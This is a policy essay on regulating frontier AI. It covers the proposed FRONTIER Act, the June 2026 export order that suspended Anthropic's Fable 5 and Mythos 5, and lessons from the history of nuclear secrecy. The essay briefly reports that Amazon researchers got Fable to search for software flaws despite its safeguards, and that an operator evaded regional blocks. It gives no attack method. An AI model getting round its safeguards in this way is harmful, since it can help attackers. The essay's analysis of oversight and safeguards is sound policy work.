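The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026. It went to committee that month, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with revenues above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual outside audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also have to keep a government-licensed verifier that could access their records at any time. If Alder had spent $1 billion, it would need the audit but not the verifier.

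The verifiers would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is sensible in principle, but two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions when weighing faster vaccine research against a small chance of an epidemic.

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. The secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. The secretary would have to justify the order in a hearing, and the company could challenge it in court. Alder would risk a fine of up to $10 million a day for ignoring an order. An order would work well for a hosted model, but if Alder had published the weights, it could only stop the company from distributing more copies.

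The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds. That would help developers who fear improvised orders like those issued in June. Trahan told Nolan that she wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned".

In September, senators were working on a separate bill that would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the federal government block a release, which the company could challenge in court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, specifically mentioned biological and nuclear threats. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a different bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that would make monitoring mandatory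 and put an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which already oversees the NNSA and its weapons experts.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes intervening earlier. He calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside tests, with evaluators working inside the companies, and for letting the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

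If officials blocked a model's training rather than its release, there would be no weights to steal or publish. But they would have to predict what the model will know before it exists. For CBRN knowledge, they could instead allow training on condition that the developer filters the data, which would be much less intrusive.

Gao reports that OpenAI favours one federal standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic would keep the state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. Google proposes a federally supervised, industry-backed body to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favour open weights, oppose early restrictions on models themselves.

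### Objections to a licence

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping its own regulation, often to keep competitors out. Unlike Anthropic, a start-up cannot afford a floor of resident evaluators. The secrecy of the August framework makes this fear more reasonable, because only a handful of companies took part. Adam Thierer, of the think tank R Street, described the process to Nolan as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

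Lawmakers can answer part of this objection by exempting small companies, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do. But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. If Alder earned $400 million instead of $2 billion, its model would give the same answers, but California would not require a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments. The legislature concedes in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may come to pose a catastrophic risk and that further laws may then be needed. It would be better to base the requirements on how a model performs on CBRN tests, although small developers would then have to pay for the tests.

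A licence could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. A licence to publish weights would be one of these rules if weights count as speech, but that is unsettled. Even a duty to disclose information can fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain content. A narrow rule against expert help with mass-casualty weapons would be easier to defend than a general licence, because the public interest is strong and the rule would affect little ordinary speech.

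Review delays also raise fears of losing ground to China. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. A 30-day review that delayed a release by its full length would use up about 14% to 25% of that lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up about 30% to 75% if it slowed development by as much. These are serious drawbacks, though a company can do some of its other launch work during a review.

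The objection is much weaker against a duty to restrict CBRN answers. Alder could train its model as fast as before and add a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable. Alder might lose some customers who are biologists, but it would keep nearly all the others.

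## Can a government restrict access to a model as an export?

The US government did so for 18 days in June 2026. It told Anthropic to obtain an export licence before letting anyone other than US citizens and permanent residents use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone. Officials were worried about hacking and did not mention CBRN weapons, but the government could use similar powers against a model that helps people make such weapons. No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful.

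### The order and its withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small group of security partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable search for software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow method that exposed minor flaws, and that other public models could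 find the same flaws.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign person access, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models within hours but kept its other models available.

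Two weeks later, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered these organisations' foreign employees and that Lutnick could change the list at any time.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained another classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate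 with the government on future models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Emailing a controlled design to a foreign factory counts as an export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, and other departments license exports of arms and nuclear technology.

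Companies usually consult a published list to see whether they need a licence. But BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, effective immediately, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. BIS has used these letters mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. The letters normally concern particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

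An export restriction on a model could apply to people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If a company in Chicago gives controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

The letter cited two legal grounds, and neither fits well. One is a regulation about items that might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how this justifies a ban on Canadians. The regulation would make more sense if officials were worried about a particular leak. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were concerned about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern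 with the company.

The other ground is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section also provides for interagency consultation and public notice. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had skipped this process in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that a letter of this kind did not require one.

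### Weights, answers or access

When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model stays on a server and only text crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling:

| What the government controls | Which foreigners it affects | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | People who handle the file, mostly Anthropic's staff | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
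| Certain answers | Users who receive controlled technical information | The company can't reliably tell which answers are controlled or who is asking |
| Any use of the model | All users | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly have denied access to foreign employees, including some Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards. It would not have affected Anthropic's customers.

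Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel made the case for controlling answers before the order, in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The regulations define technology by its content, as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A missile guidance design is equally useful to a foreign army whether it comes from a stolen document or a chatbot. The company providing the model would be the exporter because it decides who may use the model, and it could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering.

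Information that is already public is generally exempt from export controls. Khawam and Schnabel argue that this doesn't exempt everything a model writes, since a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending an answer to one person is not publication. With help from an expert on arms export rules, the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers. The testers asked only straightforward questions, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

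This theory supports blocking particular answers better than banning a whole model, and it is very hard to apply. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the result depends on who receives it. The same information might require no licence for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. Commerce could argue that Fable's filters were too weak to separate these cases, so only a complete ban would work. But that argument depends on how serious Amazon's finding was, and the letter did not specify which controlled items Fable's answers would help anyone make.

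In practice, the order controlled all use of the model, which is the approach with the weakest basis in past guidance. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS still had them on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

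The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Someone with enough access could copy many of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can recover the source code from it with enough work. Distillation is a good reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts, but it hardly justifies requiring a licence for one question from a Canadian.

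The regulations also exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exemption. That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users receive no part of the model, because if they don't receive any of it, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once access returned. The government's interpretation therefore remains untested. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS can restrict other models if their developers bypass the government's voluntary review.

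### Free speech and fair procedure

The digital rights group EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same First Amendment problems as restricting encryption software did. People use models to learn, write and argue, so banning all use of a model because of what it can do in one field restricts a lot of lawful speech. EFF also thinks export controls are easy to abuse when officials impose them on one company without clear standards. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans.

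The government could answer a First Amendment challenge by arguing that it was restricting a hacking tool, regardless of the opinions people might express with it. Foreigners abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, though Americans who lost access could. The speech argument seems strongest against a ban on all use, and much weaker against a rule against providing detailed help with an attack or a weapon.

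In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) objects to the procedure because people should be able to know the rules in advance and the government should treat like cases alike. But the public learned of the order from Anthropic, and other companies with similar models received no such letter. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose while a flaw remains unfixed, because a full explanation could help attackers. Once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, Commerce had less reason to withhold the standard it had applied.

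Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of a short suspension, but it is less convincing for a power with no time limit and no independent review.

### Encryption in the 1990s

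From 1954 the United States classed encryption as a munition, like tanks and missiles, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. This restriction became hard to sustain once banks and online shops needed encryption too. American companies had to sell weaker versions of their products abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, for free, and it spread over the internet. Campaigners printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts to show how odd the rules were.

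Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge agreed that source code is speech, and an appeals court took a similar view in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000. By then the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list and lifted most limits on exporting retail and open-source products.

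EFF emphasises that the courts in these cases protected code as speech. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says the debates that followed settled that governments can control intangible code. Both are partly right, because the courts recognised source code as speech without abolishing export licensing.

The Bernstein precedent helps open-weight developers more than companies like Anthropic, which sell access to hosted models without publishing them. Bernstein wanted to publish source code he had written, which other programmers could read. A developer publishing weights has a weaker version of the same claim, because people don't write weights by hand and can't read them as an explanation.

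PGP was also harder to withdraw in practice than Fable. The government could not recall it because anyone with a copy could pass it on, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable in an evening.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on several technologies, including encryption, encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. He thinks loose controls also fail, because some products inevitably reach China and Russia. For AI, he concludes that no choice is clearly better than staying ahead.

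### The rescinded rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. The rule did not restrict open-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

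The rule avoided most of the dispute over Fable because a file of weights is much more clearly technology than a conversation is. It would have affected whether a company could run its model in a foreign data centre or give a foreign customer a copy, but not what a foreigner could ask a model running in the United States.

It was also public and applied to a whole class of models, so companies could plan for it. By June 2026 the list had no usable entry for a model like Fable. The administration had dropped a general rule as too burdensome, then 13 months later imposed a much broader restriction on one company by letter. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish a temporary control based on technical criteria, so every developer would at least know where the limit is.

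### What the 18 days achieved

The order showed how fast a government can act against a hosted model. Analysts at CEPA, a think tank, note that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable before its release, yet Anthropic disabled it within 24 hours of another company's complaint. A new regulation would have taken far longer. Restoring access took 14 days for the first Mythos users and 19 days for Fable users.

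Checking nationality proved impractical. An IP address shows at best roughly where someone is, not their citizenship. Even if a check stopped 99.9% of 100 million foreigners trying to use Fable, 100,000 would still get in, and each one's access might count as an unlicensed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need nationality controls of their own.

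The government soon stopped using nationality to decide who could have access. When it restored access to Mythos on 26 June, it approved organisations by name and let their foreign staff use the model. This resembles trusted access, except that officials chose the customers. It worked because Mythos had few users, and could not have worked for a public product like Fable.

The shutdown cut off many people the government presumably wanted to help. An official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, but the shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days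 later. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says customers will now expect that the government could also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google.

The order had no effect on models from other companies. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable had in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests don't show that those models matched Fable at harder attacks. But anyone who wanted to do what Amazon had shown could have done it with another model throughout the ban. Graylin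 and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that U.S. export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

Whether that makes such an order pointless depends on its purpose. Hoefer contrasts controlling only models that add to what an adversary could already do with controlling any model that has a dangerous ability. The order was hard to justify under the first approach on the evidence made public, and Commerce should have written to several companies under the second. The second approach is easier to administer and lets a government act before an ability has spread too far to recall, but it could cover nearly every leading model.

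The government did gain from the episode. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness and promised officials earlier access to new models and prompt warnings about serious safeguard failures. The company might have agreed to much of this anyway, since it already worked with CAISI and has called for a law that lets the government block unsafe releases.

### An export order about weapons knowledge

The legal basis could be firmer if a model gave dangerous answers about CBRN weapons. According to Just Security's analysis of the directive, Commerce can send "is informed" letters about activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials would not have to rely on a regulation about military intelligence. They could also point to particular answers containing controlled information, such as how to produce a listed toxin.

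Nationality would still be a poor way to decide who gets those answers. The restriction would block a vaccine researcher in Germany but let an American planning an attack keep using the model. A state programme could get access through a cooperative American company or by giving false details, much as the operator in the chikungunya case got around Anthropic's regional blocks.

Export rules can also hinder safety work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, December 2025) warned that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, if a company needs a licence before a foreign virologist on its staff can test a model's knowledge, it might skip the test or give it to someone less qualified.

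An export order is therefore most useful in an emergency, to cut off access to a hosted model whose safeguards have failed. Even then, a law that let officials suspend the dangerous function for everybody, with a deadline and a hearing, as the FRONTIER Act would, would be better. Under such a law, Anthropic could have disabled one function for all its users without knowing anyone's nationality, and foreign scientists could have kept using the rest of the model.

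## Did keeping nuclear weapons knowledge secret work?

Secrecy probably slowed some nuclear weapons programmes and made them more expensive, but it didn't stop determined countries from learning how to build a bomb. The United States has tried several kinds of secrecy, including an agreement among physicists and a law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists. The main history is Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021). *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews to which Wellerstein replied, quotes his admission that he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works.

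### Physicists who censored themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee from the Nazis, worried about nuclear explosives years before anyone knew whether they were possible. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off further ones, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

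After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, a chain reaction looked much more likely. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group of physicists in Paris. As Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately and publish nothing if the danger proved real. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues.

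Szilard and his friends worked out a scheme that protected authors' credit. Journals would accept papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but delay printing them. Authors would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, as did the editor of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important American papers.

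Joliot refused in April 1939. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and could have lost funding if somebody else published first. A mistaken news report had also led his team to think an American group had already announced the main result. The team's next paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to theirs.

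One laboratory's refusal defeated the plan. A second attempt in 1940 worked better because the war had changed people's minds and journal editors enforced it. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded the editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which passed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around June. Either way, American physicists were censoring themselves well over a year before the United States entered the war.

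One of the results that physicists in the United States withheld was a finding by Fermi and a colleague that a common material was suitable for building a nuclear reactor. German scientists later measured the same material, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and turned to a rare one that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

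The committee came too late to stop a paper from Berkeley, which appeared in June 1940 and drew protests from as far away as Britain. The physicists who wrote it had not realized that their work was relevant to weapons. The withheld papers came out in 1946. APS News (2024) reproduces a letter in which the editor of *Physical Review* warned that publishing them even then might attract criticism.

### Restricted Data and clearances

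The army took over from the physicists' committee when it began running the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. It investigated people before giving them a clearance, or official permission to see secret information. It also divided the work into compartments so that each person learned only what the job required. Under this need-to-know rule, a cleared metallurgist could not see the bomb's design just out of curiosity.

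These measures kept the project out of the newspapers but did not stop spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb and passed information to the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at preventing leaks to the press, allied countries and legislators than at catching spies.

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published Smyth's account of the project. It concentrated on the physics because the engineering was more secret. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues point out that, as a result, many readers came to believe that a single scientific secret explained the bomb.

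The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the legal category of Restricted Data, which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power. Unlike most government secrets, which become secret when an official classifies them, Restricted Data is secret from the start unless the government releases it, so people often call it "born secret". Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that about three people had probably written the clause, which is still in force.

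Keeping all information about nuclear power secret would have made a civilian industry impossible, so Congress revised the Act in 1954 and the government began releasing large amounts of information. The studies it declassified for a 1955 international conference in Geneva helped fill 16 volumes, and a second conference in 1958 produced 33 more. Weapons design stayed secret, and people who worked on it needed a "Q clearance".

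### Licences for nuclear know-how

A company can help a foreign nuclear programme without revealing any secrets, for example by sending an engineer to advise on a reactor. Such help is covered by a regulation known as Part 810, which controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*.

Part 810 gives general permission for many exports and requires specific authorisation for the rest. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) reports that companies may now send certain technology and assistance to 51 destinations without specific authorisation. The general permission excludes sensitive nuclear technology. According to eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, it can cover a foreign employee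 from an unlisted country who works at a licensed American nuclear facility, if the employee meets certain conditions. The Department of Energy can fine companies that break the rules.

Part 810 is a much better template for AI rules than the order that shut down Fable, because its requirements depend on the technology, the destination and sometimes the workplace. A similar rule for AI could let nearly everyone use a model for most purposes and require permission only for a short list of hazardous subjects.

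However, licensing does little to prevent theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge blueprints from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and later supplied a black market. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea used his network, and Pakistan and North Korea built weapons.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about how many more would follow. They called this the "Nth country problem". In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California began an experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a credible weapon without any secret information. The National Security Archive (2025) describes the experiment using declassified but heavily censored records.

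Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently earned their doctorates and had no experience designing weapons. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could use published literature, unclassified computing and other technical support, but no classified information. A monitoring committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

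Livermore expected the experiment to last a year, but it took about three, and the physicists put in roughly three person-years of work. In April 1967 their design was ready for a "hypothetical test". Weapons experts then told them it would have produced an explosion of about the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

The final design was credible, according to the declassified summary, though that judgment was made without a real test. The National Security Archive gives the experiment's overall conclusion as follows: a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The Energy Department still withholds most of the detail and the list of published sources that the physicists used. Although the design came entirely from unclassified sources, it became Restricted Data as soon as the physicists wrote it down, which is why Livermore had given them Q clearances.

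The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep the principles of a bomb from trained people, but weaker evidence about whether an ordinary group could build one. The physicists did not build the weapon, and their plan assumed that their imaginary country had factories and laboratories. They estimated that the plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. All three physicists were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, according to James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the Manhattan Project did not.

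### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland and asked it to check the technical facts. Morland had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates from encyclopaedias, other public sources and interviews. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

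The government relied on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It argued that even facts from public sources can become secret when combined. The magazine replied that other countries could find the same facts, that the predicted harm was a guess, and that the First Amendment forbids the government to block a publication in advance except in the most extreme cases. The magazine also wanted to show the public that nuclear secrecy gave a false sense of security.

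In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren accepted that the magazine had a strong constitutional claim but sided with the government. He had read statements from experts on both sides and concluded that the article contained important ideas that were not public. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, but he did not think it would let somebody build one in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people.

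In 1971, the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the papers concerned past events and no specific law forbade their publication. He compared Morland's article to reports of troop movements in wartime, which an older decision had said the government could keep out of print. He also reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but that wrongly allowing it could lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse.

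The weakness of this last argument is that a judge who compares a restriction on speech with the end of civilisation will nearly always choose the restriction, however unlikely the catastrophe is. The comparison is useful only with an estimate of how much the article would raise the risk, and the experts disagreed completely about that.

The government's case weakened after Warren issued the injunction in March. Two secret reports describing the same ideas turned out to have been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, because someone had declassified them by mistake. In June, Warren refused to lift the injunction. He held that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and noted that the library had removed them as soon as it discovered the error. He could not tell whether foreign agents had already read them.

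Other people then revealed the information the government was trying to keep secret. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes a letter in which physicists at another government laboratory listed published sources for a senator. The Energy Department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, disclosed the secret in a second letter, which another newspaper published. The government dropped its case, an appeals court cancelled the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restraint on publication had lasted six months and nineteen days.

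The case collapsed before any higher court decided whether Congress can make secret the conclusions a private person draws from public facts. MTSU says Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but other judges don't have to follow it. A Justice Department lawyer explained the government's difficulty: "Nobody really knew, and nobody could know, what was out there."

### What secrecy achieved

The effect of nuclear secrecy is hard to measure because nobody can compare the actual history with one in which governments published everything. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. American intelligence had predicted a test by about mid-1953, so officials overestimated how much time they had. Some historians think that even the information Soviet spies stole did not speed up the Soviet bomb by much, if at all.

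Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the Soviets mainly used Fuchs' information to check and coordinate their own research. They could not simply follow it as a blueprint, because ordinary Soviet materials such as solder and glue differed from American ones and Soviet engineers had to work out their properties themselves. As at the Stepnogorsk anthrax factory, they still needed experience even though they had good instructions.

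Wellerstein finds that having or lacking written information rarely explains whether a country succeeded in getting the bomb. Expense, politics, treaties, allies and sabotage explain more. According to an essay in Asterisk, the knowledge got out quickly, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, mainly because most of the others decided against building them. Nuclear material is also scarce and difficult to make, so a country that knows how a bomb works still faces most of the expense.

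Even so, secrecy may have been useful for gaining time. The wartime measurement is the best example, because the German programme went wrong on exactly the point the Americans had kept secret. The hydrogen bomb is a more ambiguous example, because Warren counts only five countries that had one about 26 years after the first American explosion, but secrecy was just one of several obstacles. Wellerstein accepts that secrecy may be justified if it raises the cost of a programme or leaves more time for diplomacy, although this is difficult to prove.

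Details have stayed secret longer than principles. The Energy Department was still withholding most of the Nth Country design more than half a century later. This is probably sensible, since details can save a weapons programme time and the public doesn't need them to debate nuclear policy.

The system also protects a lot of information that hardly matters. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same document in which different officials had deleted different passages, and by comparing the copies he could sometimes read the whole text. Most of the deletions concerned dull facts such as the size of a nozzle. An official deciding whether to release such a fact sees a tiny benefit and a remote chance of disaster, so the safest choice is always to wait. Decades of these decisions have produced an enormous number of secrets.

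Secrecy has done political harm. Wellerstein believes it discouraged public debate and so contributed to the huge size of the American nuclear stockpile. Secrecy can also hide ordinary mistakes. In 1953, the Supreme Court let the government withhold the accident report on a military plane crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. When the report became public in the 1990s, it contained evidence of negligence but none of the military secrets the government had claimed.

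### Can a model generate Restricted Data?

Under American law, nuclear weapons information that an AI model works out from public sources could probably count as secret. The legal definition of secret nuclear information depends on the subject and makes no exception for information derived this way. FAS notes that the government can classify nuclear weapons information that private people generate without its involvement, and last did so in 2001. If a model combined published facts into a correct account of a weapon's design, the government could argue that the account was secret as soon as the model wrote it.

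This theory might be hard to use against a developer. The section at issue in the *Progressive* case applies to someone with "reason to believe" that the data will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A company that has never tested its model's nuclear knowledge could say it had no such reason, while a company that tested and found a problem could not. The law could therefore discourage testing, unless the government offered legal protection to developers that report what they find.

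Testing is also awkward because the company's staff may not recognise a correct design. An official who marks an answer as correct has confirmed a secret, so the people who discuss the results need security clearances. This is a good reason for government laboratories to do the detailed tests.

Models also weaken a protection that governments never planned, which is the skill and time needed to select the relevant facts. Warren thought Morland's article was dangerous partly because of Morland's skill in recognising those facts and asking the right questions. The Nth Country physicists needed three person-years to do something similar. A model that did most of this selection in a few days would remove much of that protection.

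The library error would have worse consequences today. Los Alamos could take the two reports off its shelves, but a developer that unknowingly trained an open-weight model on such a document could not recall the model after releasing it. Governments could reduce this risk by checking training data for their own misplaced documents before training, although a list of documents to look for would be sensitive too.

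### Classifiers and the secrets they guard

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier without learning the secrets behind it, but people who use the model can still learn something from what the classifier blocks.

In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that first administered Restricted Data, had a guide for officials that began, "The areas in which we can make no comment are as follows". Anyone who read the list would know where to look for secrets. The Energy Department had the same problem with *The Progressive*, because asking a judge to suppress Morland's article suggested that he had got the science right.

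A classifier reveals less about what is secret if it blocks a wide range of topics. Suppose one of 100 nuclear topics contains an important secret. If the classifier blocks only that topic, a refusal identifies it. If it blocks 20 topics and gives the same reply each time, a refusal narrows the search only to those 20. But users then can't ask about 19 harmless topics, which is more annoying to students and engineers. A company that keeps narrowing the classifier to please them may gradually reveal which topics are sensitive.

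Wellerstein also warns that people inside the secrecy system are bad at judging what outsiders already know. Some of what they protect is on Wikipedia. A company that receives indicators from the government should compare the blocked subjects with ordinary reference works, or it may withhold school physics for no benefit. It can make this comparison without learning which of the remaining subjects are secret.

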